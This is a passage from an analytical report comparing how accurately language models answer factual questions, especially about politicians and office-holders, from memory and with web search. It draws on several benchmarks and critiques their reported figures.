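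On the news questions, search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 37% to 83% and Grok 4 Fast's from 24% to 83%. The 37% overstates what GPT-5 mini remembered, because a model can pick a plausible option without knowing the fact. When GPT-5 mini chose an answer without search, it was right 72% of the time, even though it had presumably never read about the events.

Mistral Small's accuracy rose only from 39% to 42% with search on. Its search tool worked well enough, since the model was right on 38 of the 39 questions where it searched, but it didn't search on the other 152. The instructions may be part of the reason, because they limited searches to current information or obscure facts the model didn't know. A coding mistake left that sentence out of GPT-5 mini's instructions.

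The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan gave each model a score from −1 to 1, adding points when it searched and answered correctly and mostly deducting points when it did not search. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". A question like "Who is the mayor of Ashby?" has no such cue, though its answer may have changed recently. GPT-5 mini and Grok scored about 0.84 on questions with a cue and about 0.58 on those without.

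### Old facts in "Look It Up"

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) is a more detailed study of facts that models could have learned in training. Its current version reports tests from August 2026. Kale selected 783 questions about facts tied to a date before the models' training cutoffs, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. Each question should be answerable with a single lookup. Each model answered once without search and once with its maker's built-in search tool, which it could use at most twice. The questions included no instruction to search. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer or an accepted variant.

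Kale also wrote 288 questions about facts that had changed since training, such as who runs a company. Kale did not ask these with search off, because a model working from memory can only give the outdated answer.

| Model | Old facts, from memory | Old facts, with search | Changed facts, with search | Changed facts, separate Google search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
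| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

Search raised every model's score on old facts, by 14 or 15 points for the larger models and 32 or 33 for the smaller ones, so it is useful for more than news. The facts were old enough to be in the training data, but without search the smaller models could produce only about half of them or fewer. GPT-5-mini with search did better than GPT-5 from memory.

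A rise in the average doesn't reveal whether search also makes some answers worse. For that, Kale compared the two answers to each question where the model chose to search. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the 783 questions:

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong from memory | 295 | 143 |

Without search, Haiku got 243 of these questions right and 438 wrong. Search corrected 295 of the wrong answers, about two-thirds, and made 33 of the right ones wrong, about one in seven. The net gain of 262 correct answers is 33 percentage points on the full set of 783 questions, which matches the rise in Haiku's overall score. The search fees were $7.38, or 2.5 cents for each corrected answer.

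Haiku got 176 questions wrong with search on, and it had also gotten 143 of these, about four in five, wrong without search. So when Haiku searches and still gets something wrong, it usually didn't know the answer and the search didn't help. It had answered the other 33 correctly without search, but search may not have caused all of those errors, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

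Kale's tables for the other models can't be used this way because they don't match the overall scores. GPT-5's table covers 655 of the 783 questions, of which it got 237 right from memory. Even if it got the other 128 right, it would score 365 out of 783, or 47%, but its reported score from memory is 75.5%. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could score at most 52% from memory, but its reported score is 73.1%. GPT-5-mini's table matches its score from memory but not its score with search.

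Search improved GPT-5's result by 15 points according to the overall scores, but by 37 according to its table, which lists 309 answers that search corrected and 22 that it made wrong. It isn't clear which numbers are incorrect. Kale concludes from these tables that search corrects more errors for larger models, while smaller models use it more to confirm what they know. That conclusion needs better data, because only Haiku's figures add up throughout.

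Kale found that accuracy was lower when a model searched more. Haiku was right 78% of the time after one search and only 35% after two. The paper suggests that unnecessary searching can do harm, but the simpler explanation is that a model searches again when the first search fails, which happens on hard questions. Braintrust saw the same pattern and also warned that harder questions may explain it. In its test, GPT-5.6 Terra with built-in search was right on 90% of questions after one search and 26% after five or more. Whatever the cause, a long series of searches is a reason to doubt the answer.

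### Confidence after searching

The models in Kale's study also gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. Kale grouped the answers by score, compared each group's average score with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the differences. This average is called the expected calibration error, and it is zero when the average score matches the share of right answers in every group.

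| Model | Calibration error from memory | Calibration error with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The models became more accurate with search, but their stated confidence became less informative. Kale attributes this to overconfidence, which seems plausible because a model with search can cite a page to support its answer even if the page is about the wrong year.

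But overconfidence can't fully explain GPT-5's reported calibration error of 17 points with search. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so even if it had claimed to be certain of every answer, its confidence would have been only 9.3 points too high on average. Either it was also underconfident on many correct answers, or the calibration figures cover a different set of answers from the accuracy figures. In either case, a confidence figure stated after a search deserves less trust than one stated without a search.

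### Facts that changed after training

Kale's 288 questions about changed facts come closest to the everyday question of who holds a post now. Many are about a role, an office or the leadership of an organization, and they use the present tense without a date. The model's remembered answer to each question is out of date. Kale checked the new answers against sources such as Wikipedia's revision histories and news reports.

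None of the four models got more than 72% right with built-in search, partly because they didn't always search. GPT-5 searched on 92% of the questions, Sonnet on 94%, Haiku on 91% and GPT-5-mini on 87.5%. Every answer they gave without searching was necessarily wrong. When a user asks one of these models about a new office-holder and sees no sign of a search, the name it gives may be out of date.

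But failing to search explains only some of the errors. When GPT-5 did search, it was right about 78% of the time. Searching on every question with the same success would have raised its score from 71% to about 78%, well short of the 91% it reached with Kale's alternative.

In that simple alternative, a program sent a query to Google for every question and took the titles and short excerpts of the top two results. The same language model summarized them and answered from the summary, with its own search tool switched off. This improved every model by 19 to 25 points, and Haiku, the weakest, did better this way than GPT-5 with its built-in tool.

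Kale's program changed several things at once, including the search engine, the number of results and the choice of whether to search at all, so the 20-point gap between it and the built-in tools can't be attributed to Google's results alone. The questions may also favour the program, because Kale kept those that a single good query should answer, and let the people who checked a sample of them use Google or Bing. A model would have more reason to control the search process itself on harder questions, which need several searches. The comparison does show that the answers were easy to find, so the built-in tools' errors were not caused by information missing from the web.

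Two people read samples of the wrong answers that models gave after searching and sorted them by cause. The shares in the table are for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the examples come from the whole study.

| Cause | Example | Old facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor query | Asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, the model searched for "OKF CEO" and gave a later one | 57.8% | 39.4% |
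| Poor source | Asked for Mozambique's president in 1996, the model relied on a newspaper article from 1975 | 27.5% | 47.9% |
| Misused evidence | Asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, the model found a list that included Paris 2024 and answered Tokyo | 14.7% | 12.7% |

The most common cause of error was a bad query for old facts, often one that omitted the date or the full name, and a bad source for changed facts. Bad sources were probably a problem for changed facts because old pages stay online, and an article naming last year's minister looks as authoritative as one naming the new minister. Models seldom had the right information and still gave a wrong answer.

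The figures for the other models show the same pattern but are less reliable. GPT-5's three shares for changed facts add up to 106.8%, even though each failure should have only one cause. Kale also describes a sample of 150 wrong answers per model on old facts, but the overall scores imply that only Haiku gave that many and that GPT-5 gave about 73.

### Biographies split into single claims

Longer answers, such as a summary of a politician's career, can be partly right. FActScore, a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore splits a biography into single claims. "Jane Holt, a former teacher, became mayor of Ashby in 2019" would become three claims: that she used to teach, that she became mayor of Ashby, and that this happened in 2019. A checker looks up each claim separately, and the score is the share of claims confirmed.

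That share is a measure of precision. It doesn't penalize a biography for leaving out a prison sentence.

The original study found that Perplexity, which searched the web, wrote more accurate biographies than ChatGPT, which worked from memory at the time. But these were two separate products, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of search.

OpenAI ran a cleaner comparison for the GPT-5 system card by testing each model with browsing on and off. It used the biography requests from FActScore and two sets of requests for detailed answers from LongFact, one about particular things, such as people and places, and the other about broad concepts. OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each answer, then checked them on the web in batches of ten. The table gives the share of claims o3 found to be false with browsing off and on, taken from the card's charts.

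| Model | Biographies, off | Biographies, on | People and places, off | People and places, on | Concepts, off | Concepts, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
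| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 9.6% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Search helped most with biographies, which contain many dates, places and job titles that a model can get wrong. Browsing cut the share of o4-mini's biographical claims that were false from more than a third to one in twenty. Search made little difference on broad concepts, where o4-mini's error rate rose slightly.

Accuracy also depended on the model. GPT-5-thinking made fewer errors per claim when writing biographies of well-known people from memory than the older o3 did with browsing.

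Answering from memory, GPT-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong but only 3.7% of the claims in its FActScore biographies, partly because a model writing freely can stick to what it remembers well. The FActScore biographies are also of notable people, so the low error rate is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be about minor officials.

The checker, o3, searches the same web as the models it checks, so it can accept a false claim that both found on the same page. Everyday requests also seem to be harder than these tests. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's. For GPT-5-thinking, that is more than four times its error rate on biographies.

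### Answers that have to cite their sources

Citing sources from memory is especially hard for models because a citation is a string of names, titles and dates that may appear only a few times in the training data. Akari Asai, of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tested this on computer science questions for the journal *Nature*. GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong, according to an extract in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. GPT-4o produced about twice as many bad citations.

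Fan and colleagues built a much harder test, HalluHard, around citations. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge picks out up to five claims per answer, fetches the sources, including PDFs, in full where it can, and checks whether each source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

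For programming, the judge instead checks for invented software packages and functions, and a single one fails the whole answer. The table shows hallucination rates, so lower is better.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
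| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than a quarter, but GPT-5.2-thinking did no better on legal cases with search, and Opus did slightly worse on programming. These last two differences are only two or three points, so search probably failed to help there rather than did harm.

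On the research questions, Fan and colleagues found that search made wrong or nonexistent references much less common. The share of claims with such a reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Search helped much less with references that exist but don't support the claim. With search, 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's still had that problem.

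Part of the difficulty is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may therefore see only the title and abstract and guess the rest. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers. Encyclopedia articles are easier to open and quote correctly, which may explain much of Claude's advantage with search. A real link is therefore good evidence that the cited page exists, but much weaker evidence that it supports the sentence.

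OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five areas, including legal and regulatory questions. On HalluHard, the same model's rate with search was 38%. OpenAI's grader checks for factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, while HalluHard uses questions designed to be difficult and also counts a true claim as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong source for it. The 38% is therefore not the share of claims that are false, and it doesn't measure how often the model misinforms people. It is still relevant to a lawyer who has to put the model's citations in a court filing.

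### Why the gap varies so much

Measured in percentage points, the effect of search seems to be all over the place. It looks somewhat more regular as the share of errors that search removed:

| Test and model | Errors from memory | Errors with search | Gap in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking | 45% | 5% | 40 | 89% |
| News questions, Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 21% | 54 | 72% |
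| News questions, GPT-5.6 Terra | 49% | 19% | 30 | 62% |
| Old facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 25% | 33 | 57% |
| Biographies, o3 | 24% | 6% | 19 | 76% |
| Biographies, GPT-5-thinking | 4% | 1% | 3 | 73% |
| HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 30% | 30 | 50% |
| HalluHard, GPT-5.2-thinking | 54% | 38% | 16 | 29% |

(For the short questions, "errors" means everything the model didn't get right, including questions it declined to answer. For the long answers, it means false or unsupported claims. The table leaves out the FACTS scores for memory and search, because those two tests use different questions.)

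Search removed roughly three-quarters of the errors both for GPT-5-thinking on biographies and for Claude Sonnet 5 on news. GPT-5-thinking gained three points and Claude gained 54 because Claude made far more errors from memory. How many errors a model makes from memory depends on the model and on which questions the test's developers choose. SimpleQA's developers picked questions that models got wrong, and LiveNewsBench's developers picked recent events. The same models would show no gap on a test about the capitals of large countries.

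With search on, a model's errors depend more on how hard the evidence is to find and read. SimpleQA questions each have one short factual answer that appears on at least two websites, and search removes nearly all the errors. HalluHard often requires a model to read a long document and report it accurately, and many errors remain. A question about a local politician could resemble either. The date of an election may be on the first page of results, while finding out how the politician voted on a planning dispute may require reading the council's minutes.

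## Tests on politicians and office-holders

Most of the tests so far mix politicians with singers, footballers and scientists. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) tested models on politicians alone, with and without search. The models had to reconstruct each person's whole career, education, party history and close family, which required a much longer answer than a name or a date.

The sample has 200 US legislators and 200 cabinet members from other countries. The cabinet members are a random draw from WhoGov, a database of more than 58,000 people who served in cabinets between 1966 and 2023. The test covers over 10,000 facts.

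### How PolitNuggets works

For most of the tests, Zhu built a search system instead of using a commercial product. One copy of a model supervises, keeping a summary of the findings and a list of gaps. Another copy runs the searches, opens pages and saves useful passages. A third turns the results into a list of dated events. The system makes at most three attempts to fill each gap and at most 100 calls to the model in total. When it started from little more than a name, Grok 4 Fast took about 15 search steps per politician and processed about 460,000 tokens.

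One of the politicians is Erik Solheim, a former Norwegian environment minister. The system first found his main posts on government and parliamentary websites. It then found a consulting job from 1985 to 1987 in a Norwegian encyclopedia, and the names of his first two schools in a newspaper fact box. It missed his year as an air force conscript and his time as head of a foundation that works on plastic waste.

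Zhu scored the answers at two levels. An event counts as correct if the role, the organization and the years are right. Its details also count as correct if the months are right to within one month and the official title is exact. For example, the system said Solheim became head of the UN Environment Programme in January 2016, but he started in June, so the answer counts as a correct event with incorrect details.

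Nobody has a complete record of 400 political careers, so Zhu built a list of true facts from the search runs. When a run produced a new fact, GPT-5-mini checked it against the pages the run had saved, and Zhu added it to the list if the pages supported it. Zhu then removed every fact that already appeared on the politician's Wikipedia page.

The facts on the list seem mostly correct. GPT-5-mini was instructed to lean towards "likely true" when the evidence was thin, but when Zhu had a separate search service check 2,243 of the accepted facts, it rejected only 82, or 3.7%. Student assistants regraded 40 politicians by hand, and their scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.87.

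### The scores

The table shows F1 for events. In the column for supplied passages, each model read the passages Grok had saved during its searches (about 30,000 tokens per politician) and did not search.

| Model and politicians | From memory | Supplied passages | Search, starting from Wikipedia page | Search, starting from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, US | 0.216 | 0.626 | 0.768 | 0.766 |
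| Grok 4 Fast, other countries | 0.188 | 0.616 | 0.712 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, US | 0.251 | 0.667 | 0.638 | 0.671 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, other countries | 0.192 | 0.674 | 0.679 | 0.618 |
| Qwen3 225B, US | 0.187 | 0.621 | 0.499 | not tested |
| Qwen3 225B, other countries | 0.156 | 0.595 | 0.440 | not tested |
| Qwen3 80B, US | 0.194 | 0.572 | 0.510 | not tested |
| Qwen3 80B, other countries | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.412 | not tested |

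No model scored above about 0.25 from memory. Grok with search scored 0.766 on US politicians and 0.708 on the others, more than triple its score from memory. Zhu also tested a commercial product, Google's Gemini Deep Research, which did about as well as Grok (0.778 and 0.701) when it started from the Wikipedia pages.

With search, Grok's main weakness was leaving events out. For US politicians, about nine in ten of the events it listed were right (precision 0.898), but it missed about three in ten of the events on Zhu's list (recall 0.691). For the other politicians, its precision was 0.864 and its recall 0.614.

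The two Qwen models did better with the passages that Grok had found than with their own searches, even though those searches started from a Wikipedia page. They could read the evidence reasonably well once they had it, so their trouble was mostly in finding it. However, when Grok read the full web pages, about 300,000 tokens per politician, its score on US politicians dropped from 0.626 to 0.538.

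### How much of the gap is real

Search raised Grok's score on US politicians by 0.55, a larger gain than in almost any other test. Several features of PolitNuggets affect this gain, and most make it larger than it would be for an ordinary question about a politician.

PolitNuggets excludes every fact that is on Wikipedia, and this probably affects its scores more than any other design choice. Models train on Wikipedia, and the facts there tend to appear on many other pages too, so the test leaves out the facts that a model is most likely to recall. In an invented example, a career consists of 30 facts, 15 of which are on Wikipedia. From memory, a model gives 12 of the Wikipedia facts and 2 of the others. With search, it gives 14 and 10. Search then raises recall from 47% to 80% over the whole career, a gain of 33 points, but from 13% to 67% on the facts that PolitNuggets counts, a gain of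 53 points. A score of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that a model can recall only a fifth of a senator's career. A model that can list every office the senator has held may still score close to zero if those offices are all on Wikipedia.

Compiling the list of true facts from search runs also favours search. Search runs lose no points for missing a fact that none of them found, because it isn't on the list. If a search run finds a new fact, its saved pages can justify adding that fact to the list. An answer from memory has no saved pages, so a true fact that came only from the model's memory appears to count as false.

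The choice of models probably widens the gap a little further. Zhu used fast, cheap models from 2025 to keep costs down, and the largest models of late 2026 get considerably more rare facts right from memory.

Zhu gives precision and recall separately only for the search runs. This hides what kind of mistake the models make from memory, though it doesn't bias the gap between search and memory in either direction. Grok's score of 0.216 from memory could mean that it listed very few events and got 90% of them right, with a recall of 12%, which would make it safe to use but not very informative. It could also mean that it listed as many events as there were to find and got 78% of them wrong, which would make it dangerous.

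The scores for exact details contain an error that works in the opposite direction. An answer can only have the exact details right if it has the event right, so the score for exact details should never be higher than the score for events. But it is higher in six of the eight memory results, including Grok's on US politicians (0.248 for exact details and 0.216 for events). Some of the search scores are also wrong. The paper's table gives Qwen3 225B an average F1 of 0.335 on exact details for US politicians, but it can be at most 0.275 given the average precision and recall that Zhu reports.

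A likely explanation is that the averages for exact details leave out politicians for whom the model got nothing right. Models would get nothing right for many more politicians when working from memory, so the error would raise the memory scores most and make the gap between memory and search look too small. Grok's reported gap on exact details for US politicians is only 0.26 (0.248 from memory and 0.506 with search), and the true gap is probably larger. The event scores look much less affected, since only one search score for events is higher than its precision and recall make possible, and only by 0.01.

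These points make the gap of 0.55 a poor estimate of how much search helps with a typical question about a politician, but they don't eliminate the gap. With an F1 of 0.216, Grok could have remembered half of the listed facts only if about 86% of the events it gave were counted as wrong. Either it left out most of the facts or most of its answers failed the check, and neither is good enough for someone who needs to know about the less famous parts of a politician's career.

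### Models that remember more also search better

Zhu found that the models with higher memory scores also tended to do better with search. Gemini and Grok beat the two Qwen models both from memory and with search. According to Zhu, this is because memory helps a model tell people with the same name apart, write better queries and identify useful pages. If a model has memorized that Solheim led Norway's Socialist Left Party, it can search in Norwegian for his name and the party's, and ignore pages about any other Erik Solheim.

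This is plausible, but it is based on only four models, two of them from the same family. The rankings for memory and search also don't match exactly, because Gemini did slightly better than Grok from memory but worse with search. Better models may also be better at most tasks, so memory may not be what makes them search well.

In Braintrust's news test, by contrast, models that knew almost nothing about the events did as well with search as models that knew a good deal. The two results are compatible. A question about a single news event usually contains the words needed to search for it, but a request for a whole career gives the model only a name, so it has to work out what else to look for.

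### US politicians and politicians elsewhere

From memory, every model scored lower on politicians from outside the United States, with drops ranging from 13% for Grok to 24% for Gemini. With search and only a name to start from, Grok and Gemini both scored about 8% lower on politicians from other countries, so search narrowed the difference in relative terms but did not remove it. Grok's difference of 0.058 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.095, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

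The pattern has exceptions. When Gemini started from the Wikipedia page, it did slightly better on politicians from other countries than on Americans, and clearly better on exact details about them. The introduction to PolitNuggets mentions drops of up to about 40% for politicians outside the US, but the largest drop in its tables is 19% with search and 27% from memory.

Language explains at least part of the difference. Much of the evidence on foreign ministers is in their own languages, and the models that were worse at extracting facts from passages in other languages also did worse on these politicians.

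The two groups also held different jobs. The Americans are legislators, many of whom get little attention outside their own states, while the others all served in a national cabinet. The difference would probably be bigger if the American legislators were compared with backbenchers from Norway or Colombia.

### When there is already a good page to read

*Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search system to measure how much a model gains by looking beyond a politician's Wikipedia page, which is often the first thing a search finds. It has the same lead author as PolitNuggets, so the two studies are not independent. Unlike PolitNuggets, it counts the facts on Wikipedia.

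The sample consists of 198 Americans and 200 ministers from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Americans are divided equally between cabinet members, state governors and members of the current Congress. The same model wrote up each career three times: from the Wikipedia page alone, from an open search, and from a search with Wikipedia blocked. The table shows changes in percentage points relative to the Wikipedia page alone. The row for China comes from a separate test, in which the starting point was a page from Baidu Baike, the main Chinese online encyclopedia.

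| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open search, US and OECD | −5.2 | +31.4 | +14.7 |
| Search with Wikipedia blocked, US and OECD | −4.1 | +24.3 | +11.7 |
| Open search, China | +1.4 | +3.8 | +2.7 |

Wikipedia's pages were accurate but left a lot out, typically early jobs, minor appointments and posts outside politics. Searching the web found many of these but also added some errors. It found little more for politicians in China, where official biographies follow a standard format and Baidu's pages copy them closely. The benefit of searching therefore depended mostly on how much the Wikipedia or Baidu page omitted. Searching raised the cost per politician from one cent to about 21 cents.

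Open search raised F1 by 15.1 points for the Americans and 14.3 for the OECD ministers, a difference too small to matter. Zhu and colleagues describe the gains as slightly larger outside the US, which is the reverse of their own figures.

With open search, F1 reached roughly 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for Grok in PolitNuggets. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from counting the easier facts on Wikipedia. This supports the suspicion that PolitNuggets makes politicians' careers look harder to research than they usually are.

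The models could clearly turn a long official biography into an accurate list of posts, so reading was not the main obstacle here either. The researchers gave several models the Baidu pages of 197 Chinese officials and compared the results with a database that trained research assistants had compiled, mainly from the same pages. The best models found 10 to 16 percentage points more of the true career events than the assistants had. The pages may have grown since the assistants read them, which would inflate the models' lead.

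Zhu and colleagues also ran the models without any outside sources and report that both precision and recall were poor. The models left out many facts, and many of the claims they did make were wrong. This helps answer a question that PolitNuggets leaves open, which is whether models answering from memory just give short, careful answers.

### Checking what politicians say

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models judge whether claims are true, rather than whether they know who held which post. It used more than 6,000 claims rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. Many of the claims came from politicians, and others from sources such as Facebook posts. The models had to give each claim one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that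 they did not have enough information.

The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. A model that rates everything "False" scores badly, even though "False" is the most common rating.

Standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32 when answering from memory, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.38. The table shows the four models for which the researchers could compare memory, built-in search and summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

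| Model | From memory | Built-in search | Summaries supplied | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

DeVerna and colleagues call the gain from search moderate, but that is an average of two very different results. GPT-4o improved by 0.50, while both Gemini models got slightly worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may hardly have used its search tool. (The GPT search scores again come from separate search versions of the models.)

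The high scores with summaries should be read even more cautiously, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For each claim, a program picked the six most similar summaries out of about 24,000, and the one about that claim was among them 98% of the time. The model then had to find the right summary and copy its rating. GPT-4o's score of 0.90 shows that it can do this, but doesn't show whether it can weigh evidence and reach PolitiFact's conclusion by itself. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model tested, did poorly even at copying, scoring only 0.38 with the same six summaries.

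GPT-4o's score with search has a similar problem, because 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, where the verdict is near the top. This helps someone who wants to know what PolitiFact concluded, but the score is little evidence of how the model would handle a new claim that no fact-checker has written about yet. DeVerna and colleagues did not test new claims separately.

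The low scores from memory are also partly due to the rating scale. Whether a misleading statistic is "Half True" or "Mostly False" is a matter of judgment, and a model can have the relevant facts right and still give the neighbouring rating. DeVerna and colleagues cite Hoes, Altay and Bermeo (2023), who found that the much older GPT-3 rated nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims correctly when the only choices were true and false. A macro F1 of 0.26 is a bad result for an automatic fact-checker, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4o is wrong about three-quarters of political facts.

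### Questions about government services

People also ask chatbots about the government's rules and services. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built a set of 22,066 questions and answers from the British government's website, on subjects such as benefits, taxes and immigration. They tested eleven models on part of the set, giving them brief instructions with each question but no documents. They left tests with search for later, so the results don't show what search would add.

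The models' average F1 ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, far above the memory scores in PolitNuggets. One reason is surely that the rules on child benefit appear on many more websites than a junior minister's first job, which may appear on only one.

But the grading also looks generous. The reference answers average about 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, and Claude's answers made about 17 more separate claims than the references did. If each fact in a reference answer could support only one claim, the references would need nearly 60 facts each for Claude to score 0.87 with that many extra claims, too many for 80 words. Several claims can rest on the same fact, but people who checked the lists of claims found little overlap. The grader, a small Llama model, probably accepted many claims that the reference answers did not contain.

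The models seldom abstained. When given no sample answers, none of them declined more than 1.4% of the questions, and Qwen3 32B declined none. Scores also varied a lot from one question to the next. Majithia and colleagues conclude that the models usually answer well but fail unpredictably, and a user who always gets a fluent answer has no way to tell whether it is a good one.

### Who holds the post now?

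None of these four studies asked models to name the current mayor of a town, the members of a local council or the full membership of a parliament. The Chinese sample comes closest because it includes officials of the same rank as city mayors, but the models were given those officials' biographies. Any estimate of how well models answer questions about mayors and councillors from memory therefore has to be based on how well they recall rare facts in general and how quickly the answers go out of date.

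The second part can be estimated with a simple formula. Let T be the average time that someone stays in a post and L the time since the model's training cutoff, both in years. Assume that every post is equally likely to change hands at any moment, regardless of how long the current holder has been there. The chance that a post does not change hands over the period is then e^(−L/T), so the share of posts with a new holder is about

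1 − e^(−L/T)

If people stay in office for four years on average and the cutoff was one year ago, this gives 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. The table shows other combinations. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of any real group of officials.

| Average time in post | Half a year after cutoff | One year after cutoff | Two years after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 22% | 39% | 63% |
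| 4 years | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 8 years | 6% | 12% | 22% |

A model that knew every office-holder at its cutoff would still give the wrong name for 22 out of 100 such posts a year later. If it knew only 90% of them at its cutoff, it would get about 30 out of 100 wrong.

Real posts don't change hands this evenly. When a whole council is elected on the same day every four years, almost no seats change hands in most years, but many may change in an election year. The formula works as an average over many councils with different election dates, but it can be badly wrong for any one of them, because the changes in a single council depend on whether the town has voted since the cutoff.

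The estimate is probably too favorable to the models in one respect, because it assumes that they know about every change up to the cutoff. A mayor who took office a month before the cutoff may appear in only a few training documents, while the previous mayor appears in years of local news. Models learn frequent facts better than rare ones, so a model may well name the previous mayor even though the change came before its official cutoff.

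These errors are also hard to notice, because the outdated name belongs to a real person who held the post, and nothing in the model's memory contradicts it. A model can be well calibrated about the world at its training cutoff and still be overconfident about who is in office today. Its confidence reflects how well the training data supported the old answer, so a later election doesn't lower it.

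Search can correct an outdated name, but only if the model uses it and finds a current page, which the models in Kale's test often failed to do. A model answering from memory could mislead people less by giving the date its information comes from. For example, "Jane Holt was mayor of Ashby in early 2025" stays true after she leaves office.

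## Where answers with search still go wrong

A model answering with search has to decide to search, write a query, choose a page, read it correctly and, if the page contradicts its memory, decide which to use. It can go wrong at any of these steps. On questions about current news, most errors happen before the model has found the right page.

### Same-day news in six languages

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models on news that was usually less than a day old. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles from each of the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Gemini 3 Flash turned these into 25 multiple-choice questions per service per day, each about a specific detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Each model answered all 2,100 questions with its maker's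 search tools switched on.

Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The multiple-choice format raised these scores, because the right answer was always one of five options. On another day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the models had to answer in their own words. With search off, the models still picked the right option for 51% to 61% of the English questions, far more than the 20% they would get by guessing at random.

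Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant material, or too little | 38.8% |
| Used a relevant source that gave different details | 32.7% |
| Found the answer but gave it in a form the program couldn't score | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or memory | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 4.5% |
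| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The top two rows account for 71.5% of the errors and misreading accounts for very few, which fits Kale's analysis of failed searches in "Look It Up". The shares are approximate, since all three graders agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues think the share for outdated information is too low, because many mistakes about dates ended up in the second row.

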